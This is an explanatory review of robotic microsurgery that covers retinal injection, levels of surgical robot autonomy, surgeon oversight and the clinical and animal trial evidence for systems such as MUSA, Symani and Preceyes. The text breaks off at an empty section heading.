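# Autonomy and human oversight in robotic microsurgery

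## What is microscopic surgery, and what does autonomy mean for a surgical robot?

Microsurgery is surgery on structures so small that the surgeon needs a microscope or similar magnification to see them. Eye surgeons operate this way on the retina, ear surgeons on the inner ear, neurosurgeons on the surface of the brain, and reconstructive surgeons on vessels less than a millimetre wide. Surgeons first used robots in 1985, for brain biopsies (Yang, Kang and colleagues, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, 2026), and engineers have since built robots for microsurgery.

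Most of these are surgeon-controlled robots, which move their instruments only as the surgeon directs, moment by moment. The surgeon may steer from a console (teleoperation) or hold the same instrument as the robot, which steadies it (cooperative control). Some laboratory systems carry out a step themselves, such as driving a needle the last fraction of a millimetre into the retina while a surgeon watches. Engineers, surgeons and regulators have not settled how much of an operation a machine should do on its own, or whether a supervisor can still step in at such small distances.

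### The scale of the work

The usual unit is the micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre. The central part of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue lining the back of the eye, averages 271 micrometres thick in normal eyes, according to *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*. It thins to 253 micrometres at the very centre and reaches about 322 in the ring around it. Retinal veins are on the order of 100 micrometres across, as Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues note in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026).

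Surgeons sometimes peel away the internal limiting membrane, the innermost layer of the retina. Published figures for its thickness vary widely. Hoxha and colleagues give 2 to 3 micrometres, Yang and colleagues give 0.4 to 1.4, and *Magnification‐Invariant Retinal Distance Estimation for Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Laser Aiming Beam* gives 10.

Reconstructive surgeons work on a slightly larger scale. In supermicrosurgery, they join vessels 0.3 to 0.8 millimetres in diameter, for instance to restore lymph flow after breast cancer treatment. *First-in-human robotic supermicrosurgery using a dedicated microsurgical robot* tested robotic surgery for this purpose. In the smallest of these vessels, a slightly misplaced stitch can cause a clot or a leak (*Bridging the Gap between Microsurgery and Supermicrosurgery*).

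The human hand is not very steady at this scale. Physiological tremor, the small involuntary shaking that everyone has, moves an instrument tip by 100 to 200 micrometres from one extreme to the other during retinal surgery. Hoxha and colleagues trace this figure to measurements by Singh and Riviere with a motion-sensing tool. This movement is between a third and three quarters of the thickness of the central retina.

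The size of hand tremor depends on what the hand is doing and how the tremor is measured. *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries* compiles root-mean-square values (a kind of average displacement, always smaller than the full swing) of 14 to 142 micrometres for a tool the surgeon is trying to hold still, and 59 to 341 for a grasper as it closes. One recording made during membrane peeling gave only 38. According to Yang and colleagues, tremor limits an unaided hand to placing a moving tip within 40 to 100 micrometres of its target, roughly the width of the vein the surgeon might be aiming for. The margin for error is small because the retina does not regenerate.

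### One operation, step by step

Subretinal injection, which places a drug, gene therapy or cells beneath the retina through a very fine needle, is one procedure where these distances matter. The retina's light-sensing cells rest on a supporting layer, the retinal pigment epithelium. The subretinal space lies between the two, so a treatment released there touches the diseased cells directly. *Surgical Approaches to Retinal Gene Therapy* (Patel, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 57% of retinal gene therapies take this route. One of them is voretigene neparvovec (Luxturna), the first gene therapy that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for a retinal disease.

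The surgeon first makes three ports, each roughly half a millimetre wide, through the white of the eye. The surgeon then works through these ports to remove the vitreous, the clear gel that fills the eyeball, and frees it from the back of the retina so that nothing blocks the needle. Each port acts as a pivot for the instrument passing through it. According to Hoxha and colleagues, an instrument inside the eye can only tilt in two directions, roll about its own axis and slide in or out. Sideways force at the port strains the eye wall and can turn the whole eye.

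In the next step, the approach, the surgeon picks a site away from blood vessels and badly wasted retina, as *The Role of Subretinal Injection in Ophthalmic Surgery* advises, and lowers a very thin tube called a cannula towards it. Robots tend to make this movement in two stages. In *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures* (2025), an experiment on four pig eyes, the robot moved to about 1 millimetre above the retina, then covered the remaining distance in steps of about 1 micrometre.

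The tip then has to pierce the retina and stop. In *iOCT-guided simulated subretinal injections*, another set of pig-eye experiments, the operators approached the retinal surface at 30 to 60 degrees, advanced gradually, and stopped as close to the pigment epithelium as they could without touching it.

A needle that crosses a layer of thickness *T* at an angle *θ* to the surface travels *T*/sin *θ* through it. For a retina 271 micrometres thick, that is about 313 micrometres at 60 degrees and 542 at 30 degrees, so the distance the needle has moved is not enough to determine the depth of its tip. A tip that stops short leaves fluid in the vitreous cavity or splits the layers of the retina, and one that goes too far injures the pigment epithelium or delivers the drug behind it.

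Once the tip is in place, the surgeon injects, usually with a foot pedal. In many operations the surgeon first injects around 30 microlitres of salt solution, which lifts the retina into a blister, or bleb. The treatment, typically 50 to 300 microlitres, follows through the same hole. High injection pressure can damage the retina. Patel and colleagues cite work on living pig retinas in which injection at 32 pounds per square inch did significantly more damage than injection at 14. The rising bleb can also stretch the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision, until a hole opens in it, so Patel and colleagues favour a puncture at least 3 millimetres from the fovea.

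The cannula has to stay still throughout the injection, inside a blister that is changing shape. The surgeon then withdraws the cannula, washes out any virus that has leaked back into the eye and closes the ports. The patient lies flat for an hour or more so that the blister does not drift.

### What the surgeon can see

The surgeon watches all this from above, through the pupil, with an operating microscope. The microscope gives a sharp view across the surface of the retina but a poor view of depth, the direction in which the needle is moving. The forces in a subretinal injection are also too small for a human hand to feel, so the surgeon depends almost entirely on sight, as Arbabi, Hoxha and colleagues explain in *Scene Graph-Driven Haptic Feedback for Safety Enhancement in Robotic Ophthalmic Surgery* (2026).

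Optical coherence tomography (OCT) supplies much of the missing depth information. It works a little like ultrasound but uses light. The scanner sends a beam into the tissue and uses the reflections to measure the depth of each layer at micrometre resolution. One sweep of the beam gives a cross-section, and many sweeps side by side give a volume. Some operating microscopes have a built-in scanner, so the surgeon can watch the tip sink through the retinal layers and see whether fluid is collecting in the right one. Patel and colleagues credit this with making the injection safer and more precise. *The State of Intraoperative OCT in Vitreoretinal Surgery* is slightly more cautious and says the feedback could limit complications such as bleeding and reflux.

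OCT has gaps too. A single cross-section shows the needle only if the slice runs through it. The cannula also casts a shadow that makes the tissue next to it hard to see. In images from two patients in *Technique of retinal gene therapy*, the tip is out of focus in the microscope view and can be located on the OCT by this shadow. Yang and colleagues add that surgeons often have to combine the microscope and OCT images mentally, from separate screens. They want faster three-dimensional scanning before anyone relies on OCT to guide a robot through a whole operation.

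### Automatic and autonomous action

A robot that moves without a hand on the controls may still be doing something very simple. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues distinguish automatic from autonomous behaviour. An automatic system follows a fixed, predictable procedure and can make small corrections, but it fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous system can cope with a large change by making a new plan.

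A robot programmed to advance a needle 300 micrometres along its axis and stop is automatic. If the retina dents under the tip before giving way, or the patient's eye turns, the robot still advances 300 micrometres and the needle ends up in the wrong layer. An autonomous robot would detect on the OCT that the tissue had moved, work out a new path or depth, and perhaps back out and start again somewhere else.

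Many real systems fall between automatic and autonomous. A robot that continuously measures its distance to the retina and adjusts its speed to match is sensing and adapting, but only within a narrow range, so on this definition it probably still counts as automatic. The distinction also doesn't depend on whether the software uses machine learning. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) report in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that most of the independent action in today's surgical robots comes from conventional feedback control.

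### Levels of autonomy

Because there is no sharp line between the two categories, researchers prefer a scale. A 2017 editorial in the journal *Science Robotics* brought the idea of numbered levels to surgery from self-driving cars. An international technical report on medical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, supplied a way to describe what a machine does. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises it as four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

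Lee and colleagues combined these in a scale called Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR). Level 0 is surgery without a robot. The other levels differ in who does the planning (generating and selecting), the acting and the watching.

| LASR level | Who plans | Who acts | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon, while the robot steadies, scales or limits the motion | Surgeon, with aids such as tool tracking |
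| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon, who supplies the settings and selects the task | Robot, for a preprogrammed task | Robot; the surgeon may supervise |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot proposes plans for this patient; surgeon picks or revises one | Robot | Robot, which updates its plan from live data; the surgeon may supervise |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot selects the plan; surgeon approves it | Robot | Robot, which can call for help; the surgeon supervises |
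| 5, full autonomy | Robot, with no approval | Robot | Robot; the surgeon may supervise |

At Level 1, the surgeon performs a subretinal injection by moving a handle, and the robot repeats the movement on a smaller scale with the tremor filtered out. The robot may also push back or give a warning. Arbabi and colleagues built a handle that vibrates when the needle points more than 1.7 degrees away from its target, which is still Level 1 because the surgeon does all the steering.

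An experiment in *Improving Needle Penetration via Precise Rotational Insertion Using Iterative Learning Control* (2025) comes close to Level 2. The researchers lined up the needle with its target in a pig's eye beforehand. A surgeon then chose the depth on the OCT image, the robot drove the needle there, and once the surgeon confirmed that it had arrived, dye went in to raise a bleb. The robot contributed nothing to the plan. (The fit is not perfect, since LASR has a Level 2 robot monitor its own action, and in this case the surgeon judged whether the needle had reached the target.)

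The injection would have been at Level 3 if software had read the same OCT image and offered the surgeon a choice of sites and depths, and the robot had then carried out the chosen plan and revised it as the tissue shifted. The needle might still have followed the same path. Levels 2 and 3 differ mainly in where the plan comes from, so a higher level is not evidence that a robot is steadier or more accurate.

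A Level 4 system would choose the site and depth, then pierce, inject and withdraw after the surgeon approved. It could request help if its uncertainty grew too large, but by definition it must be able to finish without help. A Level 5 system would plan the whole operation, including the preparation, and begin without approval. Both are hypothetical for this operation, and no robot on the US market had exceeded Level 3 when Lee and colleagues searched the records in December 2023.

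Authors assign different autonomy levels to the same kind of robot. Attanasio and colleagues put plain teleoperation at Level 0 because the robot only copies the surgeon, whereas LASR puts it at Level 1. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, assign Level 4 to robots that mill bone according to a plan the surgeon has validated, while Lee and colleagues assign such robots Level 3. Gumbs and colleagues also put laser eye surgery at Level 4, which is debatable because the surgeon sets the parameters.

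### What the number leaves out

LASR grades a robot by the most autonomous thing it can do, regardless of how long it acts alone. A robot that follows the surgeon's hand for an hour and takes over for the last 300 micrometres is Level 2, and so is one that runs a long automatic sequence from start to finish. At an illustrative speed of 100 micrometres per second, a needle would cross the central retina in about three seconds.

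The level of autonomy also doesn't measure risk, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge depends on the procedure. On their list, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplant reaches Level 3, one level above the needle insertion in the pig's eye. Its mistakes are less serious, though, because a badly placed cut in the scalp destroys only a few hairs, while a misplaced needle under the retina can leave the patient unable to see with that eye.

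The definitions of Levels 4 and 5 give the surgeon the option to intervene safely, but they do not specify how quickly or by what mechanism. For eye surgery, Yang and colleagues say that engineers still have to develop a stop function that lets a surgeon take over. They suggest that the robot's own software or a physician assistant could monitor the operation, so that each patient does not need a surgeon watching. Two robots could therefore share a level even if one has a surgeon at the microscope and the other has a surgeon down the corridor. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators assess autonomy together with safety, fit with the clinic's workflow and human factors, which seems a sensible solution.

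### Controlling a robot and overseeing it

At Level 1 the surgeon controls the robot throughout, so if the surgeon's hand stops, the needle stops too. From Level 2 upwards, the surgeon sometimes oversees the robot instead of controlling it, though perhaps only for very short stretches. Human oversight here means a person's ability to understand, approve, watch, stop and take over what the robot does.

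Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw the same line for AI systems in general. They place the task and its oversight in separate layers, and the overseer monitors the task and intervenes in it. To intervene, a person has to understand that something is going wrong and have the means to change it. A surgeon with a working stop pedal cannot tell when to press it if the cannula's shadow hides the tissue layer that the tip is about to enter. Even a surgeon who sees the error on the screen cannot prevent the harm if the needle goes through the pigment epithelium before the pedal takes effect. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

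## What do surgeons gain from robots that only follow their hands?

The robots that surgeons now use on patients' retinas and small vessels are Level 1 machines, which reproduce the surgeon's movements, usually at a smaller scale. They make those movements much steadier, at least in the laboratory. It is much less clear that patients see or heal better as a result, because the trials have been small and the robots have usually been slower than surgeons working by hand.

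### Scaling, filtering and holding still

Motion scaling multiplies the hand's movement by a fixed ratio:

tip movement = ratio × hand movement

At a motion-scaling setting of 10:1, a surgeon who moves the handle 5 millimetres moves the tip half a millimetre. Tremor shrinks by the same factor. If the hand shakes by 150 micrometres, the middle of the usual range for retinal surgery, the tip shakes by 15 micrometres before any filtering.

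Scaling shrinks tremor and deliberate movement alike, whereas a tremor filter separates them by speed. Tremor typically repeats 8 to 12 times a second, according to *Robotic-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery*, an entry in EyeWiki, the American Academy of Ophthalmology's online encyclopaedia. A surgeon guiding a needle moves much more slowly, so software can suppress the fast part of the signal and pass on the rest. Heavy filtering makes the tip lag behind the hand, however, which limits how much engineers can use.

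When a surgeon tries to hold a needle still, the hand also drifts, too slowly for a tremor filter to catch. EyeWiki describes a simulation in which nine surgeons performed subretinal injections with and without a robot. By hand, the needle drifted by a median of 212 micrometres and shook by 18. With the robot, drift fell to 16 micrometres and tremor to 1. Drift was by far the larger problem in that experiment, and robots handle it well because many have a hold function that locks the instrument in place.

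The drawback of scaling is that the surgeon's hand has to move much farther than the instrument's tip. At 20:1, the hand travels 11 centimetres to move the tip 5.5 millimetres across the retina. If the handle reaches the end of its range, the surgeon may have to disconnect it briefly, move it back and reconnect it, which engineers call clutching.

### The pivot at the eye wall

A robot working inside the eye also has to keep the instrument from dragging on the port. It does this with a remote centre of motion, a mechanism or program that fixes one point of the instrument in space, at the eye wall, while the tip moves around it. The instrument then behaves like a lever, so the tip goes right when the outer end goes left.

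The lever adds some scaling of its own. In the system that Hoxha and colleagues built, the surgeon grips a handle at a distance *l* from its pivot, and the instrument tip is a distance *L* beyond the port. If the robot divides the angle of the handle by *g*, then

hand movement / tip movement = *g* × *l* / *L*

With the team's values of *g* = 3 and *l* = 100 millimetres, hand movements are scaled down 15:1 when the tip is 20 millimetres inside the eye and 30:1 when it is 10 millimetres inside. The same hand movement therefore moves the tip farther as the needle goes deeper. The team calculates that the 23 micrometres of root-mean-square unsteadiness at the handle would leave about 1.5 micrometres at the tip, but it did not measure the tip directly.

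In cooperative control, the surgeon and robot hold the instrument together, so there is no separate handle. In a system from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, the arm resists the instrument more the faster it moves, which damps quick shaking but barely hinders a slow advance. When the surgeon releases a pedal, the arm locks the instrument in place within 30 milliseconds, to an accuracy of about 10 micrometres. The robot cannot scale the surgeon's movements, because the hand is holding the same rigid tool that the robot moves, but the surgeon keeps the posture and technique of ordinary surgery.

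### Steering in a simulator

In manual eye surgery, the instrument pivots at the port, so its tip moves in the opposite direction to the surgeon's hand. A console lets designers keep or remove this reversal. Wang, Foroutani and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *A Study of Teleoperation Methods in a Simulated Virtual Eye Surgery Environment*, in which five retinal surgeons and five engineers wore a headset and steered a virtual instrument. "Inside control" moves the tip in the same direction as the hand, as if the surgeon were holding the instrument by its tip, while "outside control" keeps the reversal. The Preceyes robot, which surgeons have used in patients, uses outside control.

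The participants touched targets 0.1 millimetres wide, picked up and dropped small spheres, held a needle on a target for 60 seconds and traced a ring. Inside control at 20:1 or 30:1 gave the best results overall. With these settings, the tip took shorter paths and, in the touching task, almost never went below the surface of the retina. During the 60-second hold, the task most like an injection, accuracy did not differ significantly between the control modes.

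The surgeons did not do better with the reversal, even though they were used to it. Some of the advantage of inside control may come from scaling, because outside control left tilting movements unscaled. Stronger scaling had disoriented people in preliminary tests.

Hoxha and colleagues (2026) asked how closely steering a robot through a handle resembles operating by hand. Three retinal surgeons, six trainees and seven novices guided an instrument to five targets in a commercial eye-surgery simulator. They did this both by hand and through the handle, with the robot holding the same instrument. Earlier comparisons in other kinds of surgery had changed both the instrument and the method, so they could not separate the two effects.

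In the main trials, everyone reached all five targets both with the robot and by hand, without injuring the simulated retina or lens. The task was too easy to show which method was more precise. But on the fourth attempt, the median time was 111 seconds with the robot and 37 by hand, and the task took 58 separate movements with the robot, compared with about 17 by hand.

Most of the delay came from the robot's speed limit. It could tilt the instrument by at most 1.5 degrees per second because its joints lose accuracy above that speed, whereas hands reached 14.4 degrees per second. The handle also took a lot of work to use. Participants held down a button to aim and released it to advance, and 40% of the time they were doing neither. Their fingers moved about twice as much as in manual surgery and shook no less, so the steadiness at the instrument's tip did not come from steadier hands.

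The participants were still improving by about 27 seconds per attempt when the study ended, and a faster robot would presumably narrow the gap further. The team was testing its own device, which usually biases results in the device's favour, so these rather unflattering figures are fairly credible.

### Sewing small vessels

Reconstructive surgeons have more experience with such robots than eye surgeons do, and they mainly use two systems, MUSA and Symani. MUSA, made by the Dutch company MicroSure, has arms that hang from a ring between the patient and the microscope. The surgeon sits at the operating table and works two forceps-like joysticks. MUSA holds ordinary microsurgical instruments and scales movement down by 5:1 to 20:1. Symani, made by Medical Microinstruments, uses disposable instruments with tiny wrists, which help in deep wounds. It scales movement down by 7:1 to 20:1, and its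 handles move freely in a magnetic field, so the surgeon can sit away from the patient. Surgeons at 13 European centres had used the two systems in more than 900 operations by 2024, according to *Clinical experience in open robotic-assisted microsurgery* (Kueckelhaus, Nistor and colleagues, 2025).

The best evidence comes from *First-in-human robotic supermicrosurgery using a dedicated microsurgical robot*, a small randomised trial of the MUSA robot. It enrolled 20 women with arm swelling after breast cancer treatment, whose surgeon joined lymph vessels to veins to drain trapped fluid. Two women assigned to the robot had manual surgery after technical problems during set-up, leaving 8 robotic operations and 12 manual ones.

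Every join was open at the end of surgery. Robotic joins took 25 minutes on average, compared with 9 minutes for manual ones, and whole operations averaged 115 minutes with the robot and 81 without it. The surgeon's time for a robotic join fell from 33 minutes at first to 16. Two microsurgeons who did not know which method the surgeon had used rated the manual joins higher, at 4.0 against 3.2, although their ratings agreed only loosely. After three months, quality of life had improved by similar amounts in both groups. There were no serious adverse events, but two women in the robotic group had suspected skin infections.

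*The Current Landscape of Robotics in Lymphatic Supermicrosurgery* (Flores Garcia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later, 66.6% of the robotic group still had an open join, compared with 81.8% of the manual group. In a group of eight, one patient accounts for at least 12.5 percentage points, so this difference is weak evidence that the robot gives worse results. Arm swelling and quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups.

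Surgeons have published more studies of Symani, the newer system, but none is a randomised trial in patients. The largest series in a review by Kratzer, Ergisi and colleagues (2026), *Dedicated Robotic‐Assisted Microsurgery Platforms in Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery*, covers 100 patients and 159 joins at one centre. In three cases, the surgeons stopped using the robot and finished by hand. Two patients lost a free flap (tissue moved to another part of the body and reconnected to a blood supply), and 12% had a major complication. Across the studies in the review, 96% to 100% of free flaps survived. *The first total robotic-assisted lymphovenous anastomosis* describes later work in which surgeons used Symani to free the vessels from the surrounding tissue as well as to join them. The vessels measured 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres.

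Reviewers disagree about what the evidence shows. Kratzer and colleagues conclude that the robots are safe, effective and non-inferior to manual surgery. Flores Garcia and colleagues accept that they are feasible and safe in the short term for lymphatic surgery, but say the evidence cannot show that they are effective or equivalent to manual surgery. The second view seems closer to the data. Of the 21 studies that Kratzer and colleagues include, only the MUSA trial assigned patients at random, and most of the others had no comparison group. Without one, we cannot tell whether a flap survival rate of 97% is better or worse than the same surgeons would have achieved by hand.

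### Operating inside the eye

Four robots for retinal surgery have moved instruments inside patients' eyes. Preceyes, developed in the Netherlands, has one arm at the head of the table and a handheld controller. In 2019 it became the first retinal robot to receive a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe. Luca, from the French company AcuSurgical, has two arms and a separate console. The KU Leuven robot and its commercial successor, Mynutia, use cooperative control. EyeWiki summarises their main trials.

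| Robot | Patients | The robot's part | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceyes | 12 who needed a membrane peeled from the retina, 6 of them with the robot | Peeling | Success in both groups; no significant difference in small retinal injuries |
| Preceyes | 12 with bleeding under the central retina, in a randomised comparison with manual surgery | Advancing and holding the needle for a clot-dissolving drug | Operating time, small injuries and gains in vision similar to manual surgery |
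| KU Leuven | 4 with a blocked central retinal vein | Steadying a needle and holding it in a vein for up to 10 minutes | Feasible; one needle tip broke and the surgeon retrieved it |
| Mynutia | 20 eyes with bleeding under the central retina | Holding the needle during injections of about 3 minutes | Blood fully displaced from the fovea in 95%; later bleeding into the vitreous in 25%, tears in the pigment epithelium in 20% |
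| Luca | 7 with a membrane or a hole in the central retina | Detaching and removing the vitreous | Robotic part complete in 6 of 7; no device-related adverse events |

In the first Preceyes trial, peeling a membrane took more than four minutes with the robot and 1 minute 20 seconds by hand. (EyeWiki gives the robot's median as both 4:55 and 4:05.) Membrane peeling is a demanding test for a robot because skilled surgeons already do it well and quickly.

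The Leuven trial is a stronger case for robots, even with only four patients. The robot kept a glass needle 30 micrometres wide in a vein 100 to 150 micrometres wide for longer than an unaided hand can, which made a new treatment possible. Four operations were too few to show whether the treatment helps patients.

The complications in the Mynutia series are harder to interpret. The investigators attributed none of them to the device, and typical vision improved from counting fingers to about 20/90 within six weeks. But a fifth of the eyes had tears in the layer that the needle must not touch. Bleeding under the retina can also damage that layer, and the series had no manual surgery group to show how many tears would have occurred without the robot.

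Luca is at an earlier stage. In its trial, surgeons did the delicate work on the retina by hand, so the results provide little evidence of the robot's precision where precision matters most. AcuSurgical is now trying to raise 40 million euros, according to *Grâce à Luca, AcuSurgical s'offre une vision à long terme* (Cazalet, 2026).

Other companies are starting with cataract surgery, a much more common operation at the front of the eye. The Israeli company ForSight Robotics announced in April 2026 that a surgeon had used its Jasper robot for a whole cataract operation, without general anaesthesia (Becker's ASC, *ForSight Robotics completes world's 1st fully robot-assisted cataract surgery*). The surgeon sits at a console and remains in full control. Surgeons in the Philippines have since brought the total to twelve, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli Robotics firm ForSight aims to revolutionize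 eye surgery with precision technology*, and the company is seeking approval in the United States and elsewhere.

ForSight estimates that Jasper could raise a surgeon's output from 10–20 cataract operations a day to 70 or 80. By contrast, the robots in the trials above were either slower than hands or about as fast, and twelve operations are not enough to test ForSight's estimate.

The clinical results in eye surgery are reassuring but modest. EyeWiki cites a 2024 systematic review that found no difference in harm to the eye between robotic and manual surgery and no consistent advantage in effectiveness. It also cites a 2026 literature count in which only 10 of 98 studies with substantial data involved patients.

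### Time, touch, price and training

The most common complaint is that operations take longer with the robot, as 25 of the 30 clinical studies reviewed in *Challenges of Robot‐Assisted Surgery in Reconstructive Microsurgery* (Cai, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reported. Practice helps considerably. One group using Symani cut its average time per join from 23.9 to 16.3 minutes within months, and another group found no significant difference from manual times in emergency hand surgery. However, some of the delay may be inherent. A randomised animal trial, *Microsurgical robotic system enables the performance of microvascular anastomoses*, matched the vessels for size and still found that Symani added about 4 minutes to each arterial join and 6 to each venous one. Setting up the robot also takes time, and two of the groups in Cai and colleagues' review found that setup time did not fall much with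 practice.

The loss of touch matters more in some operations than in others. Neither MUSA nor Symani transmits force to the surgeon's hand, so surgeons learn to judge tension by watching how tissue and thread deform. They call this skill "see-feel", and it sometimes fails. Cai and colleagues describe one case series in which surgeons blamed the missing feedback for damage to a vessel's inner lining, and others in which surgeons struggled to push needles through hardened arteries. In one MUSA series that Flores Garcia and colleagues include, the suture broke in 75% of cases.

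Kratzer and colleagues argue that in the smallest vessels, the thread or tissue often gives way before a hand would feel any resistance, so the surgeon loses little sense of touch by using a robot. This argument is reasonable for lymph vessels and stronger for the retina, where most forces are too small to feel anyway, but it doesn't apply to stiff arteries.

Robots also create a problem that hands don't. A surgeon sewing vessels in the chest rests both hands on the patient, so they rise and fall with each breath. A robot stays still while the chest moves beneath it, so its instruments aren't steady relative to the tissue. To compensate, Kueckelhaus and colleagues recommend shallower ventilation and timing each stitch to the ventilator.

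Nobody has properly worked out whether the machines are worth their price. None of the 21 studies in Kratzer and colleagues' review reported formal cost data. According to EyeWiki, a system costs from hundreds of thousands of dollars to more than a million, before maintenance, and US retinal surgeons have no dedicated billing code for robotic work. Symani's disposable instruments add to the cost of each operation, while MUSA's adapters for standard instruments keep it down.

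Training also takes time, and the published learning curves probably understate how much, because most describe one or a few senior microsurgeons. Beginners may gain more from robots than experienced surgeons do. EyeWiki describes a randomised simulator trial in which a robot made both groups more precise, but significantly reduced tissue damage only for the novices. If that holds in patients, robots might do more to increase the number of capable surgeons than to improve the best ones.

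Commercial ties are another reason for caution. Authors disclosed links to a robot's manufacturer in 11 of the 30 studies that Cai and colleagues reviewed, and in six of the seven that Flores Garcia and colleagues reviewed.

### What a steadier hand cannot fix

A robot that follows the surgeon's hand can remove tremor by scaling and filtering the motion, but it still reproduces the surgeon's errors of judgement. Suppose a surgeon believes the needle tip has 200 micrometres left to travel and the true distance is 100. At 10:1 scaling, the surgeon moves the handle 2 millimetres, the robot advances the tip by exactly 200 micrometres, and the needle goes 100 micrometres too deep.

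The microscope gives surgeons a poor view of depth, and better motors don't improve it. Preceyes lets the surgeon set a virtual fixture, here a depth limit that the instrument's tip will not cross. This guards against a slip of the hand, but the limit has to be in the right place, and the retina can move after the surgeon sets it. Researchers are therefore building OCT sensors into the instruments so that the robot can measure its distance from the tissue and update the limit during the operation.

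A steadier needle also does not help the surgeon feel when it begins to dent the retina. Experimental instruments, such as those for the Steady-Hand Eye Robot at Johns Hopkins University, carry sensors that detect the small forces involved. The robot can use the readings to limit how hard the instrument pushes on the eye wall.

Engineers can show measurements from sensors like these to the surgeon, who then has to interpret them and move accordingly, or they can let the robot act on them directly. The laboratory systems that perform injections themselves take the second approach.

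Surgeons who already work with robots appear to be interested in automation. When Kueckelhaus and colleagues polled European centres using MUSA or Symani, 75% agreed that automation was the most valuable long-term goal for robotic microsurgery. Its lead had been narrow in the first round of voting, when it received 32% of the points and making surgery less invasive received 29%.

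## How well do robots perform microsurgical steps alone, and what do the trials leave unproved?

Several laboratories have built robots that autonomously guide a needle under the retina or into a retinal vein. Most of these robots succeed in more than 80% of attempts in pig eyes removed from the body and in a smaller number of live animals. According to EyeWiki, none of the four retinal robots that surgeons have tried in people has operated autonomously.

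The experiments show that the engineering works on healthy tissue in good conditions. They provide much less evidence of how often such a robot would injure a patient, because each involved few attempts and most of the eyes were healthy, clear and still.

### From image to needle

Before the robot moves by itself, people prepare the tissue and choose the target. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University test vein punctures on live chicken embryos, whose exposed blood vessels resemble retinal veins. For the automated punctures in *A Deep Learning-Driven Autonomous System for Retinal Vein Cannulation* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed a membrane with forceps, set the needle at 70 degrees and positioned a second robot to hold the vein still. A user then marked the target on the microscope image. The team calls the system fully autonomous, but it is closer to Level 2 on the LASR scale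 because a person supplied the plan.

The software first locates the needle tip in the microscope view, using a neural network trained on images in which people had labelled the tip. It then draws a line from the tip to the target, moves the robot along it and repeats the measurement until the gap is small enough. In the embryo study, the threshold was three pixels, or about 0.18 millimetres. That was adequate for test veins 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres wide, but many human retinal veins are narrower than 0.18 millimetres.

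The microscope cannot measure depth, so the robot also needs optical coherence tomography (OCT). Scanning a full volume takes several seconds, which is too slow for steering the needle. In *Real-time Deformation-aware Control for Autonomous Robotic Subretinal Injection under iOCT Guidance* (2024), Arikan, Zhang and colleagues instead scanned a strip only 0.1 millimetres wide, taking five cross-sections in 115 milliseconds. Their network labels the needle, the inner surface of the retina and the pigment epithelium, and the software estimates the parts of each layer hidden by the needle's shadow. People aligned the scanner with the needle beforehand.

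With the needle inside pig retinas about 450 micrometres thick, the average depth error was 13 micrometres for the needle tip and 21 micrometres for the pigment epithelium. The human central retina is much thinner, so the same errors would leave less margin.

Planning the path is fairly simple once the software has located the needle and the injection target. In *Robotic Navigation Autonomy for Subretinal Injection* (Dehghani, Sommersperger and colleagues, 2023), the software estimates the needle's position and angle from the OCT, matches the robot's coordinates to the scanner's and calculates a route to the target. The last part of the route is usually a straight line along the needle's axis, which avoids dragging the needle sideways through the retina.

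The difficulty is that the retina dents as the needle presses on it, so the target moves. Arikan, Zhang and colleagues therefore define the target as a fraction of the retina's thickness:

*p* = (target depth − depth of inner surface) / (depth of pigment epithelium − depth of inner surface)

With *p* = 0.4, the target lies 40% of the way from the inner surface to the pigment epithelium. Each new scan updates the depths of both layers, and the software recalculates the target. The needle travels at full speed until it enters the retina, then slows in proportion to the remaining distance. It stops when that distance falls to 10% of the retina's thickness. The researchers chose *p*, the top speed and the stopping margin.

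In a comparison using 20 insertions for each method, aiming at the moving target produced a bleb in 90% of insertions, while aiming at a fixed point produced one in only 35%. Earlier fixed-point systems had placed the tip an average of 26 to 32 micrometres from the chosen point. But a robot can reach a point that accurately and still miss the right layer because the layer has moved.

For a vein, the robot also has to detect when the needle has gone through the wall. The simplest approach is a preset movement. De Smet, Meenink and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Assisted Cannulation of Occluded Retinal Veins*, positioned a glass needle above blocked veins in live pigs and triggered a programmed piercing motion, which worked in all nine eyes.

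The embryo system checks the result instead. It lowers the needle until one network detects contact, pushes it quickly, and uses another network to assess from the OCT whether the needle is inside. If it isn't, the robot withdraws the needle by two-fifths of the puncture depth and tries again.

Robots can also use force measurements to guide a puncture. Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Ophthalmic surgical robot for precise retinal puncture and drug delivery*, built a needle with a force sensor and a flexible joint. In live pigs, their robot punctured the retina with less than a tenth of the average force of manual injection, and less of the drug leaked back into the vitreous cavity.

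The injection itself has received less attention. Arikan, Zhang and colleagues used a pump set to deliver 0.1 millilitres in about six seconds. In the UCLA experiment described earlier (*Improving Needle Penetration via Precise Rotational Insertion Using Iterative Learning Control*), a surgeon had to confirm the needle's position before any dye went in. In the embryo study, the researchers pumped air through the needle to check whether it was in the vein, so they did not test drug delivery.

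### Results in animals and removed eyes

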